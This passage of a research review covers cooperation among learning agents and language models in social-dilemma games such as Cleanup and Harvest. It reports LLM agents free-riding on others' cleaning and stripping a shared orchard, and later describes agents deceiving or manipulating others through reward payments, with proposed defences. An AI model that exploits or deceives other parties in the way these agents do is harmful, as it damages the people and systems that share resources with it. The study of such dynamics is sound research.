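Part of the reason was that fewer agents did the cleaning. Guo and colleagues measured this with the effective number of cleaners,

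1 / (s_1² + … + s_5²),

where s_i is agent i's share of the waste that the team cleared. If all five agents clean equally, the result is 5. If one agent does 60 percent of the work and the others do 10 percent each, it is 2.5. The number fell over the trials for nearly every model.

The number could also have fallen because the agents had found an efficient division of labour, so Guo and colleagues looked at total cleaning as well. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and of Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning at a high rate, and their returns stayed steady or rose, which suggests specialisation. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less, which suggests free-riding. The agents' notes are also consistent with free-riding. One GPT-6-Sol agent recorded that it had eaten 44 apples in the second trial, up from 12 in the first, without clearing any waste. It saw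 only its own score, so it could easily attribute the increase to its decision to harvest.

In OpenHarvest, every team ate its last apple before the trial ended. Most did so early and earned little more than a simple program that always ate as fast as possible. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard alive much longer and earned an average of 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the rest. About half of Claude's lead over GPT-6-Sol came from earning more per apple, since Claude took 72 percent of its apples when they were worth the most points, versus 52 percent for GPT-6-Sol.

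Agents depleted the orchard despite knowing about the commons problem. The instructions told every agent that a patch eaten bare would produce nothing for the rest of the trial. After the first trial, a Claude agent wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." From the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents had decided that holding back was not worthwhile, and one wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". Those rivals were copies of the same model. Most teams stripped the orchard long before the last few steps of a trial, when even a cooperative team has a reason to eat everything because its agents know the trial is about to end.

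Guo and colleagues then formed mixed teams of five different models. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The mixed team ate more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team. Claude's return was far lower than in the all-Claude team, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

In OpenHarvest, one restrained agent could not help, unlike one cleaner, who can produce apples for everyone, because the other four agents could take any apples it left on a tree. The mixed team stripped the orchard as quickly as teams made up entirely of the other models, and Claude soon stopped leaving apples to regrow.

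In OpenHarvest, Claude also tried the beam, which sends its target back to a starting point and stops it from acting for 12 steps. Claude noted that hitting the worst offender once or twice made no difference. Perolat and colleagues' agents needed well over a thousand episodes to learn to protect the apples this way, whereas the language models had five trials.

To check that both games are dilemmas, Guo and colleagues told some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. In OpenHarvest, a selfish agent earned more than a cooperative one no matter how many of the others cooperated. In OpenCleanup, agents had a reason to defect out of greed. They had no reason to defect out of fear, because a lone cooperator among selfish agents earned more than a selfish agent did when nobody cooperated. This supports the earlier suggestion that Cleanup can resemble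 Chicken.

The results come from three maps and sets of rules for each game, so small differences between models mean little. Because the agents were told that only the apples they ate themselves counted toward their score, the experiment shows how well models handle a dilemma when given a selfish goal, not what they would do if they chose their own goal.

### Language models that write the policy

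A language model can also write a program that plays the game, instead of choosing each move itself. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write such programs in Python for Gathering and Cleanup. Ten agents all ran the same program, and the model revised it three times, each time after receiving the results. These results included only the average reward per agent in one condition, and added Perolat and colleagues' four measures in the other: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

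The table shows efficiency, the group's total reward per step. Cleaning reduces an agent's reward by 1 in this version of Cleanup, so the total can be negative.

| Policy | Gathering | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table of estimates | 0.77 | −0.16 |
| Hand-written rule: go to the nearest apple | 1.29 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, first attempt | 1.85 | −1.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, revised using reward only | 3.47 | 1.14 |
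| Claude Sonnet 4.6, revised using all measures | 3.53 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first attempt | 3.71 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, revised using reward only | 4.58 | 1.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, revised using all measures | 4.59 | 2.75 |

The extra measures made little difference in Gathering but helped in Cleanup. Gallego explains that a group in Cleanup can earn the same low reward because too few agents clean and few apples grow, or because so many clean that the costs outweigh the extra apples. The models cannot tell these mistakes apart from the reward alone, but too little cleaning also lowers sustainability, while too much lowers equality. Given only the reward, the models wrote programs that assigned a fixed number of cleaners, but with all the measures, their programs sent more agents to clean when the river was dirtier.

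The comparison with Q-learning is weak evidence about independent learners in general. The Q-learner was simple, choosing actions based on a few hand-made features of the game, and it received extra rewards for cooperation. The written programs could read the full state of the game and call ready-made pathfinding functions, while most of the learning agents in earlier experiments saw only the area around them.

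A follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), added a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to improve how the first one writes programs. The second model rewrote the instructions, the feedback and the ready-made functions, and kept the changes that raised a chosen score. In Cleanup with ten agents, this increased efficiency from 1.93 to 3.20 for Gemini and from 0.86 to 3.12 for Sonnet. In Gathering, which had only four agents this time, Gemini and Sonnet both reached about 2.5.

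The choice of score strongly affected which agents cleaned. When the aim was the highest total, Gemini's programs made the same agents clean throughout, and the average agent earned about 320 per episode while the worst-off agent lost 211. When the aim was to raise the worst-off agent's return, that agent earned 290 and the average was still about 316. Most of the programs did this by rotating the work. Each agent adds its own number to the number of shifts that have passed, and the result determines whether it cleans or harvests. For example, with ten agents, three cleaners at a time and shifts of 100 steps, every agent would clean for 300 of the 1,000 steps. Sonnet's programs lost more efficiency when the aim was to help the worst-off agent, dropping from 3.12 to 2.57.

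These programs do not show that self-interested learners can cooperate, because one program controls all the agents and the language model revises it according to how the whole group did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, an agent's expected reward is 1 + 3y − x, where x is its own probability of cooperating and y is its partner's. An independent learner controls only x, so it lowers x. A shared program removes the dilemma by giving x and y the same value. The expected reward becomes 1 + 2x, which is highest when the program always cooperates. Gallego acknowledges this in the follow-up, describing cooperation in these games as "a joint-optimization outcome".

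The independent learners in *SocialJax* behaved almost identically whether they shared one neural network or had separate ones, because sharing a network did not give them a shared goal. Training still credited each agent's actions only with that agent's own reward.

The programs do solve the coordination problem, which is difficult in Cleanup even for agents that want the same thing. It is unknown whether their solutions would still work among agents with separate goals, because Gallego left experiments with different programs for different agents to future work. The simplest such experiment would replace one of the ten copies with a program that skips its turn to clean.

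## How the cases compare and how social learning can be exploited

The table compares the main methods. Scores are collective returns unless a cell says otherwise.

| Method | Game | Agents | Extra information or power | Baseline | Measured gain | Effect of one selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts at the giver's expense, Lupu and Precup | Harvest | 10 | Payment channel | Same learner, no gifts | Mostly avoids the collapse; similar final result | Not reported |
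| Guilt, Hughes and colleagues | Cleanup | 5 | Others' rewards | A3C | 275 against 89 in Jaques and colleagues' comparison | Can exploit the guilty agents |
| Envy, Hughes and colleagues | Harvest | 5 | Others' rewards; fines | A3C | 750 against 485 in the same comparison | One envious agent can restrain four selfish ones, at a high cost in fines |
| Influence from a learned model, Jaques and colleagues | Cleanup, Harvest | 5 | Others' actions | A3C | 392 against 89; 588 against 485 | Not reported |
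| Inequity aversion with estimated rewards and look-ahead, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* | Cleanup | 5 | Others' observations and actions | PPO | 1,353 against 248 | Not reported |
| LIO | Escape Room | 2 or 3 | Payment channel; others' policies | Policy gradient with a payment action | Near the maximum of 9 or 8; baseline succeeds only sometimes | In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a LIO agent defects while its paid partner cooperates |
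| LOLA, Foerster and colleagues | Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 2 | Other agent's policy | Naive learners | −1.06 against −1.98 per agent per round | A naive partner earns less than the LOLA agent |
| amTFT, Lerer and Peysakhovich | Coin Game | 2 | Policies trained in advance; a simulator | Greedy pair | 63 against 2 per agent | Scores −14 against a greedy player |
| Imitators, Eccles and colleagues | Cleanup, Harvest | 5 | Innovator's observations and actions | Five selfish agents | Much higher return | A selfish innovator cooperates while the others reciprocate |
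| Reputation, Wu | Harvest | 10 | Shared opinions | Same learner, no reputation | Over 110 against about 50 apples per agent | Not reported |
| Contracts, Christoffersen and colleagues | Cleanup, Harvest | 2, 4 or 8 | Binding transfers | Selfish agents | About as good as a single controller | Can veto the contract |

### What the measured advantage shows

Most rows compare learners that differ in several ways, any of which could produce an advantage. A social learner often sees things that an independent learner does not, and its social term can change the overall size of its rewards. Its designers may also have tuned it more carefully.

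The best evidence that extra observations can help by themselves comes from Jaques and colleagues' ablated agents, which outperformed plain A3C without any bonus for influence. Only the further improvement that came with the bonus is evidence for the influence reward. Hughes and colleagues let agents observe everyone's smoothed rewards, which could have helped by itself, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the guilt and envy penalties. If the agents with delayed penalties still saw the same rewards, the extra observation alone cannot explain the gain.

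Few studies check whether rescaling an agent's own reward would work as well as a social term. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* does so with a control that adds a multiple of the agent's own smoothed reward and uses no information about anyone else. In Harvest with seven agents, the results were:

| Agents | Collective return | Gain over plain PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 211 | – |
| Rescaled own reward | 302 | 91 |
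| Benevolent, estimated rewards in the policy update | 416 | 205 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 657 | 446 |

Rescaling alone produced a gain 44 percent as large as the third row's and 20 percent as large as the fourth's. The 95 percent intervals around 302 and 416 overlap, so it is unclear how much the estimated rewards added. Studies without a rescaling control may attribute an improvement to a social preference when it has nothing to do with other agents.

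Tuning choices can make a method look better or worse than it is. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* reduces the risk of overstating its own methods' performance by choosing settings on three random seeds and reporting results on eight new ones. A rival method can look worse if its published settings are reused in a different game. Altmann and colleagues used the same basic learner for every incentive method they trained, which removes one source of confusion, but they took the inequity aversion weights, α = 5 and β = 0.05, from Hughes and colleagues.

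In Altmann and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, an exploiter gets 0 and its victim gets −3. With a guilt weight of β, the exploiter's payoff in a single round becomes 0 − 3β, which is below the −1 for mutual cooperation only if β exceeds one third. At their β of 0.05, the payoff is −0.15, so exploiting a cooperator is still better than mutual cooperation. The envy weight further discourages cooperation by lowering an exploited cooperator's payoff from −3 to −18. Inequity aversion's failure in that comparison is therefore little evidence of how it would perform with suitable weights. They also copied published scores for LOLA instead of running it again.

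The choice of measure can also change which method looks best. In the same Harvest experiment, one of the benevolent agents with true rewards collected about 560 of the group's 657 points. Nash welfare, which is close to the geometric mean of the agents' returns, was 6 for this group and 30 for plain PPO. It was highest, at 42, for the agents with a rescaled reward.

Finally, the baseline is usually a small group of identical learners, often just a pair. Wolfe and Plotkin found that selfish learners can do better in a large population when learning rates vary. They also cite work in which selfish gradient learners reached the best outcome for the group when pairs met rarely and at random. An advantage over two identical selfish learners therefore may not hold in a large, varied population.

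### Why scores do not transfer between versions

In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents scored 275 in Jaques and colleagues' comparison and 964 in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. The two studies used different maps and learning algorithms, so the higher score does not mean that the method improved. The baseline scores also differed, at 89 for A3C and 248 for PPO.

Even within one implementation, changing the number of agents can reverse a result. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, the inequity-averse agents with true rewards collected 820 apples in Cleanup with three agents, 964 with five and 345 with seven. In Harvest, the benevolent agents with true rewards earned 657 with seven agents and −2,268 with nine.

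Changes to the rules also affect measures that seem independent of scale. Altmann and colleagues' version of Harvest lasts 250 steps instead of 1,000, so a perfectly even harvest has a sustainability of about 125 instead of 500. Each agent also loses 0.01 per step, so a group of twelve loses 30 points per episode. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of the Coin Game, players wait about ten steps on average for a new coin, while the version in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* replaces it immediately. Reporting the share of coins that match the collector's colour corrects for this difference in the number of coins, but an agent that takes one matching coin and then stops has a perfect share.

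It is safer to run both methods in the same version of the game and report each one's gain over a baseline trained in that version. Dividing each score by its baseline is no substitute, because baseline returns can be close to zero or negative.

### Training everyone on the group's total reward

If every agent learned from the group's total reward, no agent would gain by exploiting another, but learning would be harder.

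Suppose each of ten agents gets an apple with probability one half in each episode, independently of the others. The variance of an agent's own reward is 0.25, while the variance of the total is 2.5. If an agent changes its behaviour and slightly improves its chance of getting an apple, its own reward and the total rise by the same amount on average. But the agent needs about ten times as many episodes to detect the improvement in the total as in its own reward.

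A related difficulty is the lazy-agent problem. Once one agent performs well, another agent's attempts to learn may get in its way and lower the total reward, so the second agent learns to do little while still receiving the full reward. In the two-agent version of Cleanup in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, one agent in each pair with a common reward did all the cleaning.

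Hughes and colleagues add that the group's reward may be unavailable for privacy reasons, and that agents trained on it become too dependent on their particular partners. They also consider such training irrelevant as a baseline, because they are asking how cooperation can arise among individuals, and using a common reward assumes cooperation from the start.

A more basic obstacle is that agents can have different owners. Two rival fishing companies would not normally train their fleets to value each other's profits as much as their own. If they agreed to, each would have an incentive to exaggerate its own rewards. For example, if an agent in an apple-gathering game reported a reward of 10 for every apple, the whole group would work to get it apples.

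A common reward is still a useful baseline, despite Hughes and colleagues' objection. If agents with a common reward do well where selfish agents fail, a conflict of interest probably explains their failure. If both fail, the game may be hard to learn. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* uses a single controller trained on the total reward as an approximate upper limit. The limit is approximate because a controller of five agents with nine actions each has 59,049 joint actions and may not find the best ones.

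### From payments to deception

Chelărescu argued in 2021 that any channel through which agents can change each other's rewards can also be used for deception. A learner adopts whatever behaviour brings it the most reward, including reward from other agents. If it accepts every reward it is offered, another agent can teach it behaviour that harms it. Chelărescu adopted a definition of deception as a "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator", and noted that most experiments in which agents could reward each other had used groups of nearly identical agents, none of which was trying to mislead the rest.

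Chelărescu's example is an agent in Harvest that can give the other agents unlimited rewards. It rewards them for exploring too little, keeps most of the apples and may even exhaust the supply.

The four-apple block from the Harvest section shows how this could work. Careful picking yields about 50 apples in a 1,000-step episode, or 25 each for two agents that share the block. Suppose one agent gives the other 0.03 of its own reward per step to stay away from the block, and later stops.

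| Situation | Payer's apples | Payer's total reward | Other agent's apples | Other agent's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Paying the other to stay away | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| After the payments stop | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

While the payments last, the other agent earns more than it would by sharing, and the payer earns 5 less per episode. The other agent is harmed if it still stays away after the payments stop. The payer then earns 25 more per episode than it would by sharing, so one such episode makes up for five episodes of payments. If the payments don't reduce the payer's own reward, as under Lupu and Precup's fixed budget, the payer profits from the start.

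The other agent might not return to the apples for a long time. A simple policy-gradient learner does not change its policy without rewards, so it would stay away unless it wandered back by chance. A Q-learner would recover more easily, because its estimate of the value of staying away would fall once the rewards for doing so stopped. In LIO's one-sided Escape Room, the agent at the lever similarly kept pulling it after the incentives no longer made up for what it lost by pulling.

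Whether the agent is worse off in this example also depends on whose interests count. If its owner cares only about apples, the agent is worse off by the owner's standard as soon as it accepts the payments, even though its total reward has risen.

### What experiments have shown

Chelărescu's review contains no experiments of its own. In the most dramatic result it cites, Lin and colleagues (2020) cut a team's win rate in the computer game StarCraft II from 98.9 percent to zero by manipulating one agent's observations. This shows how fragile a team can be, but the attack involved no payments.

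*PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested manipulation directly by placing one manipulator among LIO agents in simulated robot versions of Escape Room and the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with ten runs per environment.

In one test, the manipulator gave the other agents a constant reward of 50, five times the reward for leaving the room. The agents sometimes succeeded during the first 1,800 episodes, while they were still exploring, and then stopped cooperating. Nikkhoo and colleagues explain that such a large constant reward outweighs every other signal, so the agents' policies no longer change. Episode length may be another reason. At 50 per step, an agent gets 250 by waiting out all five steps of LIO's version of the game, but only 60 by leaving in the first step.

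This is the closest test so far of Chelărescu's idea that payments can stop agents from exploring. But it is a case of sabotage, because the manipulator gained nothing when nobody could leave. Its payments were also free and followed a fixed rule. No one has yet shown that a self-interested agent would learn such a scheme by itself, and the Harvest example seems untested.

A second manipulator kept giving rewards to the other agents but ignored the rewards they gave it. It earned more than the others, yet the group reached the best total sooner, after 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000 in ER(2, 1) and after 10,500 instead of 14,000 in ER(4, 2). This is probably because the agents need time to settle who pulls the lever and who leaves, and they have less to settle when one agent can't be persuaded by rewards to pull it. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the best total requires both agents to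 cooperate, the same behaviour benefited only the manipulator.

A third manipulator never moved. The success rate fell to zero in ER(2, 1) and ER(4, 3), where every agent is needed. In ER(4, 2), two of the other three agents could pull the lever while the remaining agent left. Nikkhoo and colleagues report that the group still reached the best total, but under LIO's rules three active agents can earn at most 8 together, compared with 18 for all four.

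Results from mixed populations are more varied. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated populations of up to 200,000 agents that met in random pairs for one-round games. In Stag Hunt, enough LOLA learners drew naive learners toward hunting together. In Hawk–Dove, a version of Chicken, the population split into aggressive and peaceful agents whichever learning rule it used. When the population included both LOLA and naive learners, each type made up half of the aggressive agents and half of the peaceful ones, so anticipating others' learning did not make an agent more likely to join either group.

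### Refusing or limiting payments

The simplest defence is to let agents refuse rewards from other agents, which LIO does not allow. But an agent that refuses all such rewards also gives up useful trades. The second manipulator in *PIMbot* in effect refused them, and it did well because others still accepted them. If both agents in ER(2, 1) refused each other's rewards, neither would have a reason to pull the lever.

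Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest that agents keep exploring independently of the incentive system. In the Harvest example, this would give the agent that stays away a chance to rediscover the apples. However, agents would also keep taking some poor actions, and in Escape Room each unnecessary move reduces the agent's reward by 1.

Recipients could also ignore any payment above a maximum. LIO's payments in Escape Room cannot exceed 2, but even that may be too much if an agent receives it at every step. An agent that pulls the lever and lets another leave in the first step would get 2 − 1 = 1, while one that waits and receives 2 at each of five steps would get 10. A limit on the total per episode would be safer.

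The group could also agree on the size of payments. In *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024), agents set the value of their tokens through decentralised consensus, which could prevent one agent from choosing an extreme value. In Kölle and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, the versions of this method produced mutual cooperation 73 to 83 percent of the time, compared with more than 87 percent for the best fixed-token method.

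Agents can also protect themselves as givers. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, the share of its reward that agent i gives to agent j is

w_ij = [Q(actual actions) − average Q over j's possible actions] / [(N − 1)(highest Q − lowest Q)],

where Q is agent i's estimated return. The average weights each action by how likely i thinks j is to choose it, and a negative share counts as zero. Suppose there are two agents, and i expects a return of 10 if j cleans the river and 4 if it does not. If i thinks both are equally likely, the average is 7. Agent i then gives j half its reward when j cleans and nothing otherwise, so a free-rider earns no gifts.

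Under this formula, however, a reliable partner earns less than an unpredictable one. If i is 90 percent sure that j will clean, the average is 9.4 and j's share falls to 10 percent. If i is certain, j gets nothing. This may partly explain why, in the mathematical analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of these agents cooperated more than half the time but, unlike in Stag Hunt, did not settle on full cooperation.

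### Reputation and detection

Agents can avoid cheaters if they know how others have behaved. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma learned to choose partners based on their past behaviour. Most agents defected at first, and cooperation spread as they became better at choosing partners. This cooperation required some agents to keep defectors in check by playing tit-for-tat, though at certain stages those agents earned less than unconditional cooperators. Chelărescu warns that a patient cheater could cooperate until others trusted it and then do more damage.

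Wu's agents always reported their opinions truthfully, but a reputation system also has to withstand lies. On a real network, one user can create many false identities to praise itself (a Sybil attack). In *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks*, Nasrulin, Chotkan and Pouwelse (2023) designed a protocol that combines users' local ratings of each other and limits how much a selfish user can gain without contributing. They deployed it to 27,259 internet users and found in a simulation that it sustained cooperation even when most users were selfish. The users were not reinforcement learners, so the result does not show how the protocol would cope with agents trained to defeat it.

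*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found that Cleanup is a social dilemma for human players too, since a player gains by not cleaning when the others clean. A reputation system would therefore have to deter people as well as programs from free-riding.

Chelărescu discusses detecting a deceiver either by testing how an agent behaves when it has a chance to cheat or by questioning it through a low-overhead communication channel. The first method relies on the assumption that an agent that has cheated will always cheat. But learning agents can start or stop cheating, so they would need repeated tests. Chelărescu also considers such tests unethical because they tempt agents to cheat.

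Chelărescu suggests punishing agents that gain an unfair advantage, which envious agents already do. But envious agents respond only to the gap in rewards, so they would also punish an honest agent that was better at finding apples.

### Safer exchanges and binding contracts

Agents can arrange some exchanges so that a cheater gains little. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents that traded resources learned to stand at least one square apart. Each dropped its resource, and they swapped places only if both had done so. If one agent offered nothing, the other had time to pick its own resource up again. The researchers tested this defence by forcing agents to cheat during exchanges. Agents developed the routine in all the experiments without anyone designing it, although meeting on one square would have been simpler.

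A payment system can also punish cheating automatically, but agents may then cheat the system itself. In Altmann and colleagues' exchange of reward differences, the algorithm applies only the lowest of the neighbours' replies, so one exploited neighbour is enough to penalise a defector, however large the group. Altmann and colleagues show that this protection holds if every agent that breaks the rules has at least one neighbour that follows them. In a ring of twelve agents, four evenly spaced rule-followers would be enough.

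Using the lowest reply also makes the method vulnerable to lies. Suppose an honest cooperator has three neighbours with the same average reward as it has. Two reply truthfully with 0 and the third falsely replies with −10. The cooperator loses 10, and if this is the only report the liar receives, the formula raises the liar's reward by 10. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation. They argue that an agent gains no lasting advantage by staying silent, because it gives up the benefits of the exchange. However, a silent defector may avoid the penalty for a time.

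Binding contracts have the strongest theoretical support, since Christoffersen and colleagues proved that they lead to the highest total reward in equilibrium. In their model, a contract changes the agents' rewards directly, so agents cannot break it, but if the agents had separate owners, someone would need to enforce it. The transfers may also have to be very large. The proof uses contracts with payments of up to the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 if the largest reward is 1 and γ is 0.99.

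Enforcement also requires knowing who broke the terms. In general, this means observing the state and every agent's actions. A simpler contract is enough if the next state reveals which agent departed from the agreed behaviour. The veto protects an agent only if it can predict what it would earn with and without the contract. The proof does not cover a proposer that exploits what the other agents cannot see.
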